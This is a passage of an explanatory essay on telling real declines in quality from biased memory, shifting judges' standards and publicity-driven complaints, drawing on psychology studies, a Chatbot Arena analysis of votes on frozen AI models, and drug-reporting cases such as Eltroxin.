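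Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, repeated the skin measurement with 97 people in the Netherlands. They used four of the original videos, including one about a fire that destroyed a town in Peru and one about an 11-year-old who makes films. The effect was less than half the original size and not statistically significant (p = 0.325). Participants frowned more at the negative stories but said the positive ones were more arousing. The two estimates are compatible, so the result does not refute the original study, but it does not confirm it either.

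News about immoral acts seems to lower people's belief in the goodness of others, according to earlier research cited in *Buffering the effects of bad news*. An overseer still cannot assume that a particular complainant is drawn to bad news. It is better to ask how the person learned of the cases behind the complaint.

### Do bad memories fade faster?

The mechanism depends more on the forgetting, so the evidence for it matters more. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite studies in which people were more likely to forget negative events than positive ones, or to misremember them as positive. They also cite evidence that negative events lose more of their emotional force, which psychologists call the fading affect bias. A diner may remember that a waiter was rude to him in 2019 but no longer feel annoyed about it.

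Rosy retrospection is a related tendency to remember an experience as better than it felt at the time. To detect it, researchers have to collect a report at the time and compare it with a later memory. Psychology in Action's *Seeing the World Through a Rosy-Colored Lens* describes a study that did this with supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore after the 2000 American presidential election. Four months after Bush won, his supporters remembered being happier in the first days after the result than they had reported then, while Gore's supporters remembered being less happy than they had reported.

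So the winners' memories became rosier and the losers' darker. If bad feelings always faded, Gore's supporters should have remembered their disappointment as milder than it was. Perhaps both groups partly inferred how they had felt from what the result meant to them. A restaurant's customers could do the same. Someone who thinks of the old restaurant as a happy place may remember its meals as better than they were, while someone who left after a quarrel may remember them as worse and so fail to notice a real decline.

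Mood may also affect what people remember. In *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, Prati and Saucet note that people might recall pleasant information better because it serves a psychological need, but that mood could produce the same pattern, since people more easily recall things that match how they feel. If mood is responsible, a customer who complains while angry may remember the old meals as worse than they were, which would make the decline look smaller.

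Memories are also an unrepresentative sample of how other people behaved. *Morality across time* reports that when Berntsen and colleagues gave people cue words, about a quarter of the memories they recalled had moral content. The person's own good deeds, such as returning a wallet found on a bus, were the most prominent. Someone trying to remember how people used to behave may therefore recall mainly their own good deeds, and then compare these with the bad behaviour of strangers on the news.

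### Filling the past with oneself

Complaints about the young show how people may fill gaps in their memories. In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) ran five preregistered studies of American adults. In the first three, 3,458 participants compared today's children with children from their own youth.

On average, participants thought children had become less respectful of their elders and enjoyed reading less, but not that they had become less intelligent. On all three traits, people who scored high themselves were more likely to see a decline. Those with the most respect for authority saw the greatest loss of respect, and those who recognised the most names on a list of real and invented authors saw the greatest loss of interest in reading. People who did well on a short vocabulary test were more likely to think children were becoming less intelligent.

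General gloom cannot easily explain this pattern. Authoritarian participants were no more likely than others to think that children's intelligence was falling, and political conservatism did not predict people's views on reading. The links were modest, though. Differences in how well-read people were accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their beliefs about children's reading. The result for intelligence is weaker still, because it comes from 134 people and only just reached statistical significance.

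Protzko and Schooler suggest that people know little about what other children were like decades ago, so they use their present selves as a guide. Someone who loves books assumes that children in his day loved them too, so today's children seem to fall short. In the fourth study, people who said they enjoyed reading now tended to remember their childhood friends enjoying it.

Once Protzko and Schooler had allowed for how much participants said they enjoyed reading, those who did better on the author test remembered their childhood friends as enjoying it less. This counts against the alternative explanation that well-read people grew up among bookish friends and remember them correctly.

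The fifth study was an experiment with 1,500 new participants. After the author test, Protzko and Schooler told each person, at random, that they had scored in either the top or the bottom 15% of the population. People who were told they had done badly believed they enjoyed reading a little less, and remembered enjoying it a little less as children. Protzko and Schooler estimate that this change in memory made them slightly less likely to believe that children's reading had declined.

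That indirect effect was less than a hundredth of a standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.04. The false feedback had no detectable effect on the belief by any other route, and it did not change what people remembered about their friends. Only the feedback was randomly assigned, so the last step, from the memory of one's own childhood to the belief about children, rests on a correlation. Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that the effects were small and that there are probably other causes.

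Another possible explanation is that well-read people see more decline in reading because they are better at spotting it. For the same reason, an overseer should not dismiss a skilled cook's complaint about the soup just because skilled cooks complain more. Protzko and Schooler admit they cannot rule out real declines, but they think one is unlikely in reading or respect because people have made the same complaints for 2,500 years. That is a good argument against a steady fall over the whole period, but not against a fall since 1980. Intelligence is a better test because they cite evidence that it has been rising in the United States, and the more intelligent participants seem to have been more wrong about it.

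*Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (Protzko and Schooler, 2022) extended the work to bad traits with 2,764 more adults. If people project themselves onto the past, those with little of a bad trait should remember past children as free of it and see the most worsening today. The study found this pattern for narcissism, entitlement, manipulativeness, impulsivity and psychopathic tendencies. For example, the least manipulative people were the most likely to say that children had become more manipulative.

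Two results fit less well with projection. People's own self-sufficiency did not predict whether they thought children had become less self-sufficient. And the most narcissistic participants saw roughly no change in children's narcissism, whereas projection alone would predict that they saw a decline. Protzko and Schooler suggest that people flatter themselves, so even narcissists project only a moderate amount of narcissism onto the past.

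Older participants also judged the young more harshly on nearly every trait. Protzko and Schooler suggest nostalgia could be one reason, citing research that people remember their childhoods more favourably as they age, but they did not test this explanation.

### When the observer has changed

A person can also remember the past correctly and still be wrong about what changed. If a diner's sense of taste has weakened, the same soup will taste blander to him than it used to. He doesn't notice that his sense of taste has changed, so he blames the kitchen. Eibach, Libby and Gilovich named this error in the title of a 2003 paper, *When change in the self is mistaken for change in the world*.

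Protzko and Schooler think that changes in older people themselves may contribute to their complaints about the young. People tend to become less narcissistic with age, and the less narcissistic they are, the more they think children are becoming narcissistic. People could therefore come to see a growing problem in the young because they have outgrown it. The data come from people of different ages at one time, so they cannot show whether this happens as a person ages.

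Unfamiliarity can have a similar effect. In *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes. Participants marked the ones they had grown up with and the ones they believed were corrupting today's youth. About 73% marked social media as corrupting, but only 5% marked radio and 2% marked novels, both of which had alarmed earlier generations. People were 56% more likely to call something corrupting if they had not grown up with it.

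The figure of 56% probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. Social media is new to most adults, but it may also do more harm than novels. When Protzko and Schooler allowed for such differences between the items, the gap fell from about 9 percentage points to about 4. Participants also read in the question that children today appear to be in decline and were asked only for the causes, which may have encouraged them to find something to blame.

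The remaining gap still matters to an overseer who has just redesigned something. Some customers will object to a new menu because it is unfamiliar. If that is the only problem, their complaints should fade as they learn the menu, and customers who never saw the old one should not share them. But people also get used to real losses, so a lack of complaints after six months does not prove that the new menu is as good as the old one.

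### The old things that survive

Even an observer with a perfect memory can see a decline that never happened if poor work is less likely to survive than good work. Suppose a town's carpenters made 100 good chairs and 900 poor ones in 1970. Owners have since thrown out 40 of the good chairs and 855 of the poor ones, so 60 of the remaining 105, or 57%, are good. If carpenters today still make one good chair in ten, a shopper will find that 57% of the chairs in an antique shop are good, compared with 10% in a furniture shop.

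This is survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that lasted. It differs from biased memory because every chair the shopper looks at is real, and she may judge each one correctly. Her mistake is to treat the surviving chairs as typical of the chairs people made in 1970.

The same thing happens wherever people keep the good and discard the bad. Radio stations still play the best songs of 1975, and a restaurant that has been open for forty years has outlasted many worse ones. Wear has the opposite effect and makes the past look worse than it was, since even a well-made chair may wobble after fifty years of use.

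### Four ways to check

An overseer can start by asking for dated examples. If a customer says a restaurant's soup has become watery, the owner can ask which evenings it was watery and when it was last good, then compare the dates with delivery notes and the staff rota. The owner should also ask about earlier bad meals, because a customer asked only about recent faults will search his memory only for those. Dated examples work best for sudden changes. If the kitchen waters the stock a little more every month, no single evening will stand out, so a customer who cannot name a date may still be right.

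Records made at the time don't depend on memory. Old reviews, diaries and complaint cards can show that a restaurant's customers were already complaining about the soup in the years they now praise. But people tend to write things down when something has delighted or annoyed them, so there are few records of ordinary meals. They may not have recorded the feature that later declined, especially if it seemed too obvious to mention. A score of eight out of ten also depends on how strict the judge was at the time.

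The overseer can also ask about cases that the person knows directly. "Has your own soup been worse this year?" is a better question than "Is the food here going downhill?" because it leaves out what the customer has read on the forum. But people seem inclined to see improvement in those close to them, as in study 5a, so a cheerful answer may also be an illusion. Direct experience is also a poor guide to rare faults. If the share of spoiled meals doubles from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, a customer who eats there 50 times a year still has about a 60% chance of getting none that year, so the fault may show up only on the forum.

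A fair comparison of old and new products includes the old ones that people threw away. The overseer can compare the share of each year's refrigerators that failed within five years, rather than comparing one that has lasted since 1990 with a new one that broke. Repair logs and warranty claims may provide the figures, but they leave out owners who replaced a broken machine without reporting it. If repairs have become more expensive, more owners will do that, and the newer machines will look more reliable than they are. A five-year count also misses faults that appear in the eighth year, and nobody has the later figures yet for the newest models.

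## Checking whether the judges have become stricter

If the average mark customers give a restaurant's soup has fallen from eight to six since 2019, the soup may have got worse, or they may now expect better soup before they give an eight.

Judges who give a mark are making an absolute judgement, in which they compare one thing with a standard they hold in mind. They rely much less on such a standard when they make a comparative judgement, in which they see two things together and decide which is better.

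### When clear failures become rare

A judge's idea of a failure can widen as failures become less common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) named this effect and demonstrated it with coloured dots in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*.

In one experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and said whether each dot was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. The mix stayed the same for some students. For the others, dots from the blue end became rarer after dot 200 and made up only 6% of the dots from dot 351 onwards. These students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The students with the constant mix judged the last 200 dots almost exactly as they had judged the first 200.

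The effect also appeared in more complex judgements. In a study of 48 students, those who saw threatening faces become rare began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and judged 240 short research proposals. For some of them, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

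The effect appeared even when Levari and colleagues told students in advance that blue dots would become less common. In another version, they asked some students to judge a colour the same way each time they saw it, and gave others the same instruction plus a chance of a $10 bonus for consistency. The instruction alone did not reduce the effect. With the bonus, the researchers estimated that the effect was about 30% smaller than with no instruction. Professionals with more at stake might do better, but an overseer can't rely on a memo about consistency to keep inspectors' standards steady.

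One likely reason for the effect is that people judge a thing by its rank among others they have recently seen. Suppose a head chef inspects 1,000 plates a week, of which 200 are clear failures, 300 are borderline and 500 are good. He sends back all the failures and 20% of the borderline plates, or 260 plates. The kitchen then improves, and he sees 20 failures, 300 borderline plates and 680 good ones a week. The borderline plates are now almost the worst he sees. If he starts sending back 80% of them, he still returns 260 plates and may conclude that the kitchen hasn't improved.

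The total in this example hides an improvement, but one cook's figures could suggest a decline. If a cook has always made borderline plates, the chef now returns 80% of them instead of 20%, although her cooking has not changed.

The effect also works in reverse. In a study of 22 students, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common for some of them, and those students became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue. Similarly, a chef in a kitchen that is getting worse may start to accept plates he would once have sent back, so a steady rejection rate does not prove that quality has stayed the same.

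Widening a category is sometimes reasonable. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. A head chef may raise his standard on purpose, but then he cannot use this year's rejections to show that the food is worse than last year's.

### When inspectors learn whether they were right

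Radiologists and airport screeners often have the opposite problem, and are more likely to miss a tumour or a weapon when it is rarer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that feedback helps explain the difference. They tested 60 people online with a similar dot task, in which the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. Each person did the task twice, once being told after every dot whether their answer was correct and once without this feedback.

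Without feedback, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue as blue dots became rare. With feedback, they called fewer dots blue and missed some that were clearly blue. Their sensitivity hardly changed, so the main change was in their criterion, which is how blue a dot had to look before they called it blue.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback can monitor only their own answers. As blue dots disappear, they notice that they are saying "not blue" more often, suspect that they have become too strict about what counts as blue, and compensate. Few blue dots are left to miss, so people with feedback learn that most of their errors are now false alarms and become more reluctant to say "blue".

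Later research supports the finding about missed targets more strongly than the finding about wider categories. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial. That difference is smaller than the overall shift, so people must also have become more reluctant without feedback, on average. The true effects may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

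The evidence for wider categories is mixed. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to search for a letter T among Ls. Making Ts rarer led people to miss more of them when they received feedback, but to report more Ts that were not there when they received none.

By contrast, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found no significant widening. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to identify abnormal blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report such cells when their share fell from 50% to 20%, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found at most a weak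 widening without feedback.

Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that the widening has been most consistent where there is no clear reference standard, as with the boundary between blue and purple. Many complaints about quality also lack such a standard. Nobody can tell a diner that he was wrong to find the soup not good enough, so he gets no feedback to keep his standard from shifting.

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect is universal. They cite research in which young women who saw more thin bodies began to judge more bodies overweight, while young men's judgements shifted with the number of muscular bodies but not with the number of thin ones. Clearer Thinking repeated the experiment on women with 201 participants and did not find the effect. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the experiment rarely showed the bodies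 that people found most ambiguous. Devine, Neumann and colleagues, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, found a smaller effect in older people, perhaps partly because they tend to repeat their previous answer.

Machines can have the opposite bias. Albrecht and Spektor trained a simple neural network to sort numbers into two categories. When one category became rare, the network was biased towards the common one and correctly identified only 61% of the rare cases. It had learned from correct labels and a penalty for errors, much like people who receive feedback. An automatic inspector trained in the same way may be more likely to miss rare faults than to report faults that don't exist.

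An overseer therefore cannot assume that feedback will keep inspectors neutral. Inspectors who get no feedback may reject more borderline work, and those who get it may miss the few serious faults that remain. Complete feedback is also impossible in most real inspections. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff checking identity documents, points out that human screeners would be unnecessary if the right answers were already known.

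Lyu and colleagues suggest mixing some control cases with known answers into an expert's normal work. Each week, two of a head chef's colleagues could grade ten plates before adding them to the rest. If the chef returns more of the borderline control plates than he did last year, his standard has probably risen. If he accepts plates that both colleagues consider spoiled, he is missing real faults. The extra cases take time, though. The effects of occasional feedback are also unknown, so the overseer may want to withhold the results from the chef and use them only to measure his standard.

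The overseer might also include a few very bad plates. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later experiment by Levari in which adding more extreme examples of the rare category reduced or removed the widening of that category. This is untested in a real inspection, but it fits the explanation that people judge by rank.

### Less evidence for decline than for improvement

A judge can also require different amounts of evidence for good and bad news. In a passage quoted by ArtsJournal, the psychologists Ed O'Brien and Nadav Klein conclude that "People demand less evidence to diagnose lasting decline than lasting improvement." They report finding this across many methods and contexts.

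The difference matters because most things vary from week to week without any trend. *When Small Signs of Change Add Up*, a review of research on such tipping points, notes that these fluctuations make it unclear when a lasting change has occurred. If people need less evidence to report decline than improvement, random variation will produce more reports of decline.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a restaurant's soup is slightly better or slightly worse than its average each week. After three worse weeks in a row, a customer decides that the soup has declined, but he needs five better weeks in a row to decide that it has improved. The average wait is 14 weeks for three worse weeks in a row and 62 weeks for five better ones. The customer has an 82% chance of reporting a decline before an improvement, even though the soup has no trend.

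Unequal thresholds can be reasonable. If missing a decline does a hospital more harm than investigating a false alarm, its staff should report declines on less evidence. But the overseer should then expect reports of decline to be wrong more often than reports of improvement. It helps to decide, before looking at the figures, how many bad weeks will count as a decline, and to ask whether the same number of good weeks would count as an improvement.

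This asymmetry can explain why people report a decline in something that has not changed, but not why they judge it more harshly each month. If their judgments keep getting harsher, the judges or the conditions in which they judge must have changed.

### Fifteen months of votes on unchanged AI models

The best evidence that judges became stricter comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site hides the models' names until after the vote.

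Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of "frozen" models. Each model was either a dated version that the developer had promised not to alter, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, or one whose internal numbers, called weights, had been published in a fixed form. The researchers excluded product names that could refer to a changing model.

They describe each vote with a simple threshold model. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives them, and let r be her threshold, the lowest quality she will accept. She votes "both are bad" if the better answer falls below her threshold, so max(q_a, q_b) < r. Suppose she rates the answers 6 and 4. If her threshold is 5, she votes for the first answer. If it rises to 7, she votes "both are bad", although she still thinks the first is better.

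The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair can therefore rise for several reasons. Voters may have raised their threshold, or they may be looking more closely and noticing more flaws, which lowers the quality they perceive. The answers may also have got worse for reasons unrelated to the voters, such as harder prompts or a change to the website.

For a given frozen pair, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose between these periods for all fourteen pairs, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

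The direction of the change is clearer than its speed. About 92% of the votes date from 2024, so the main estimate mostly reflects that year. In the month-by-month estimates, the same pairs were 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023, a rise of about 1.2 points a month. For the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.1 points a month.

If voters had become careless, they should also have become worse at picking the better answer. Among votes that chose a winner in 2024, the share going to the stronger model showed no trend. Within the margin of error, that share could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points from January to August, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share of wins fell by several points in the first months. There were few votes then, so the evidence for a stable ranking comes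 mainly from 2024.

Across the whole site, people's verdicts did not improve even though the models did. Chen, Zheng and Zhu estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

### Did the crowd change, or the people in it?

If a website's early users are enthusiasts and its later ones are more sceptical, the votes will become harsher even if no individual voter does. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested for this by following voters over time, and they ran further checks on the prompts, the models and the website.

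| Votes included | Rise in "both are bad" votes, points per month | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | ±0.35 |
| Same voter over time, seen for at least a month | 1.90 | ±0.25 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again, at least a month later | 2.30 | ±1.33 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 | ±0.25 |
| All votes, adjusted for the content of the prompt and the conversation | 1.57 | ±0.29 |
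| Easy English prompts with a single question and answer | 1.30 | ±0.33 |
| Pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 | ±0.31 |
| All votes, compared only within periods between changes to the web page | 1.03 | ±0.61 |

The second and third rows show that the rise does not come only from new people joining. The fourth row shows that later newcomers arrived with a higher standard than earlier ones, so experience on the site cannot be the whole cause. Experience may still contribute, since in the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 points more likely to say that both answers were bad.

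Chen, Zheng and Zhu think people adapted to better AI in general. According to psychologist Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, people judge each thing against a reference point formed by all the similar things they have experienced. A soup that deserves a 6 seems good to someone used to 5s, but disappointing once they are used to 7s. People who had used better models elsewhere could therefore have a higher standard by their first vote.

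People's standards seem to adapt slowly. If they shifted from one vote to the next, people should have been harsher just after seeing a strong model, but the researchers found no such effect. The test was fair because the website chose which models people saw.

But the average quality of the models rose almost in a straight line over these months, so anything else that grew steadily, such as publicity about AI or the range of tasks people used it for, would fit the votes about as well. To show that better models raised the standard, researchers would have to randomly assign people to stronger or weaker AI and then ask them all to rate the same saved answers.

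### How well the other explanations fail

The public log of votes includes each prompt's language and length, and labels for features such as complexity and creativity, but not its text. Adjusting for these features lowered the rise only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. Still, people may have learned what the models did well and started asking for things the models did badly, and the labels might not capture that change.

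Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated that if such hidden differences were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded features, they could explain all of it only if the prompts accounted for about 23% of the variation in votes. The recorded features account for 2%, so harder prompts probably don't explain the whole rise, though they could explain part of it. A comparison on identical prompts would be better. The closest available test used prompts marked as common in the log and found a rise of 1.61 points with a margin of error of 1.9, which is consistent with no rise.

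A frozen model can also give different answers if its operator changes the hidden instructions or the maximum length. The researchers checked the answer length of 40 models, and only eight passed their test for stability. The answers of the open model Llama 3 70B grew by about 6% a month, although its weights could not have changed. Either its operator had changed something or people were asking for different things. For pairs of stable models, the rise was 1.16 points a month, about a third lower than the main estimate but still clear.

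The website's voting page also changed during the study, 56 times according to the site's public code. Comparing votes only within the periods between changes removes any sudden jump that a new design caused, and leaves a rise of 1.03 points a month. The log records when the code changed, but visitors may have seen the changes later. Traffic and "both are bad" votes jumped in the last week of the study, and leaving out that week lowers the main estimate to 1.56.

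The evidence on individual voters has another weakness. The log identifies each voter by a coded internet address, which several people in an office or household may share. If a critical colleague starts using the same connection as an enthusiast, the data will show one voter becoming harsher. This problem affects the newcomers' results less, but people who arrived later may have differed from earlier voters.

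Chen, Zheng and Zhu also cannot tell whether voters demanded more or looked more closely. Closer attention might have made voters better at telling the two answers apart. The flat ranking in 2024 shows no sign of that, but this is only indirect evidence. A researcher could test which change occurred by planting known errors in saved answers. If voters now find more of the errors, they are looking more closely. If they find the same errors but accept fewer of the answers, their standard has risen.

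The checks make it likely that judges became harder to satisfy, but the size of the change is uncertain. The voters chose to visit a website for comparing AI, and the votes end in August 2024, so the public's standards may not have risen at the same rate or kept rising at that rate since.

### How other models' votes remove the drift

If judges become stricter towards everything, an overseer can measure the change on some items and subtract it from the rest. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on 18 frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more.

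For each model, they used the frozen pairs that didn't include it to estimate a month effect, which is how much more often people voted "both are bad" on the same pair in that month than at the start. They then subtracted the month effects from the votes on the model's own pairs and measured the remaining trend. For example, if the share of "both are bad" votes on a model's pairs rises from 12% to 19% between January and June, and the month effect from other pairs rises by 6 points, the corrected share rises only from 12% to 13%.

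Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Someone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them had got worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

The test is convincing because each model's month effects exclude its own votes, so if one model had declined alone, its trend would have remained after the subtraction. But the result shows only that the drift was shared. Harder prompts or a worse website could also have affected every pair, so the case for stricter judges still depends on the separate checks.

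### A procedure for separating the product from the standard

An overseer can build the same kind of correction into ordinary quality checks, first by collecting comparative judgements. A restaurant, for example, can have customers blind-taste today's soup beside soup made from the old recipe. It should also ask them whether each soup is good enough, because a customer may prefer today's soup and still find both unacceptable. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend recording these two answers separately.

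Every absolute judgement should have a date and preferably a code identifying the judge. A "good enough" from 2023 and one from 2026 may stand for different levels of quality, so the overseer should not pool them or hold both to the same pass mark. Following some of the same judges over time also helps to show whether individuals have become stricter or the group has become stricter because its members changed.

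Next, the overseer mixes frozen references into the normal stream of items, in random order and without labels. Some of the references should be borderline. In the dot experiments, people's judgements of the clearest colours changed little, so a set of only excellent and terrible soups might not reveal a change in the customers' standard. Several references are safer than one, since a single old recipe might go out of fashion for reasons unrelated to quality.

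The overseer can then subtract the drift. Suppose customers reject 12% of the restaurant's current soup in January and 20% in June, a rise of 8 points. Over the same months, their rejections of the reference soup rise from 10% to 16%, a rise of 6 points. The difference of 2 points is the estimate of how much the current soup has declined relative to the reference.

That estimate is less certain than either rise, because it contains the chance variation in both. If customers tasted 200 bowls of each soup in each month, the margin of error on the 2-point estimate would be about 10 points either way, so the restaurant could not tell whether its soup had declined. An overseer who expects small changes needs many more judgements of both the references and the product.

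The subtraction is also valid only if a stricter standard adds the same number of points to every item's rejection rate. This was roughly true on Chatbot Arena, where the rate rose by 1.63 to 1.76 points a month for weak, average and strong pairs. It cannot be true of an item that people already reject 98% of the time, because that rate can rise only 2 more points. References should therefore have rejection rates similar to the product's. The overseer should also keep the uncorrected figures, because customers whose needs have grown may be right to want more.

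### When the correction hides a real decline

The correction measures decline relative to the references, so it hides any decline that the references share with the product. Suppose the town's water starts to taste of chlorine. The restaurant uses it in both the current soup and the reference soup, so both get worse by the same amount. Customers who taste them side by side notice no difference, but they reject both more often, and the overseer subtracts the increase in rejections as if the customers had become stricter.

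The same could happen with AI models if a website cut every model's answers short. The frozen models' ratings would fall along with the others', and the month effects would account for the drop. Comparative judgements would not reveal the problem either, as long as the models' ranking stayed the same.

A saved output is a safer reference than a preserved recipe or model, because nothing that happens in the kitchen or on the website today can alter it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest fixed pairs of prompts and answers as a stricter reference. An overseer can show judges both saved answers and new answers from a frozen model. If the judges reject both more often by the same amount, they have probably become stricter. If they reject only the new answers more often, the overseer should look for something that has affected all the models, such as harder prompts or a fault in the system that runs them.

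Soup is harder to preserve than text. The restaurant could freeze portions in January and thaw some each month, but freezing may spoil them, which would make customers seem stricter than they are. It could instead cook the old recipe with bottled water. If customers like that soup as much as ever but reject the same recipe made with tap water, the tap water is causing the problem.

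## Reading a surge of complaints

A restaurant that usually gets two complaints a month about its soup gets 60 in a week. The soup may have got worse, but complaints can also increase when the soup hasn't changed.

The number of complaints about a product depends on how many people use it, how many of them have a problem, how many of those blame the product, and how many of those report it. Suppose 10,000 people take a tablet, and 1,000 of them have a headache each month. If 1% of those with headaches blame the tablet, and one in ten of those reports it, the regulator receives one report a month. Then a television programme suggests that the tablet causes headaches. If 20% now blame the tablet and half of those report it, the regulator receives 100 reports a month, even though the number of headaches has not changed.

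In stimulated reporting, publicity makes people more likely to report a problem they would have had anyway. Publicity about a tablet can also cause extra headaches through the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect a treatment to harm them. These extra headaches are real, but the tablet's ingredients do not cause them.

### Reports that follow the news

In 2017, New Zealand's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 people to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted reports of bad reactions that followed. The national monitoring centre received an average of 6 a month before any news coverage, 25.5 a month after newspaper articles in early 2018, and 79 a month from September to December, when television news ran four items on the switch.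 Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24, while reports of dizziness, which they did not mention, rose from 0.2 to 7.

Patients had been taking the new tablets for months before the broadcasts, so a change in the product is unlikely to have caused the jump in reports. The size of the jump is uncertain, because the monthly counts varied widely and the rise was only just statistically significant. MacKrill and colleagues attribute it to the nocebo effect, but a count of reports can't distinguish people who began to feel worse from people who had felt bad for months and now decided to report it. They cite estimates that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach a national database, so many old reactions may still have been unreported.

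Experiments can test more directly whether publicity changes how people feel. In *An Experimental Study of Effects of Media Implication on Self-Report Symptoms*, people who watched a video about the health hazards of mobile phones reported more symptoms than a comparison group, although the researchers called the effect minor. Publicity can also change what people do. *Media coverage of COVID-19 vaccination-associated cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* describes a surge in emergency visits for headache at a hospital in Essen, Germany, after news in March 2021 of a rare clotting risk. Some of those patients may have had headaches that they would normally have treated at home.

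People also learn from each other what to complain about. A chatbot user who had blamed a poor answer on bad luck may read a popular post about declining quality and add their own example. Li, Ma and colleagues (*Towards Trustworthy AI*, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and found that complaints about reliability were the most common kind. But they collected top-ranking posts, so their figures reflect what users wanted to discuss rather than how often the chatbots failed.

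### What a reader poll can establish

In November 2026, the technology site Android Authority published a poll about Google's AI assistant, Gemini, after threads on Reddit called it "dumber". The poll received more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% of voters said that Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20% said it had not, 14.6% were unsure and 5.6% did not use it (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*).

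If the site had chosen 1,200 Gemini users at random, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. But the voters chose whether to take part, which can skew the result by far more than that. Suppose 100,000 Gemini users see the poll and only 10% of them think it has got worse. If 7.5% of those dissatisfied users vote, but only 0.5% of the others do, the poll receives 750 votes for "worse" and 450 for the other answers. The result is 62.5% "worse", when the actual share among users who saw the poll is 10%.

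The question may also have encouraged that answer. It asked whether readers felt that Gemini had "gotten worse", and the four published answers account for all the votes, so readers apparently could not say that it had improved. Some of those who voted unsure may not have known whether it had changed, though Walker takes their votes as a sign of no perceptible change.

The poll does show that the complaint had spread beyond a few Reddit threads. Most of the voters probably didn't dislike Gemini from the start, since 71.5% of more than 2,000 votes in an earlier Android Authority poll in 2026 went to Gemini over ChatGPT. But the same people may not have voted in both polls, and someone can prefer Gemini while thinking it has declined.

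The poll cannot establish what share of all Gemini users saw a decline, or whether one occurred. If the site had also asked about other assistants and repeated the poll every few months, readers could have seen whether the figure for Gemini was unusual. The readers' comments may be more useful than the percentage. For example, one reader estimated that answers had become less comprehensive by a factor of about five, which Google could check against saved answers to the same questions.

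### Eltroxin: a small change and a large scare

Eltroxin is a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. In mid-2007 its manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, introduced a new version of the tablet in New Zealand. Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator, reports in *Eltroxin Formulation Change* that the hormone was identical and came from the same factory, but the manufacturer had changed several inactive ingredients.

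The monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug since 1973. It received the first report about the new tablet on 8 October 2007 and had 663 by the end of August 2008. Of these, 622 arrived after newspapers and television began covering the story in mid-June, according to the centre's analysis in Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*. Medsafe (2009) put the total at 1,384 by the end of December, after which reports tailed off. The review *The Nocebo Effect* uses the case as an example and calculates that the rate of reports rose nearly 2,000-fold.

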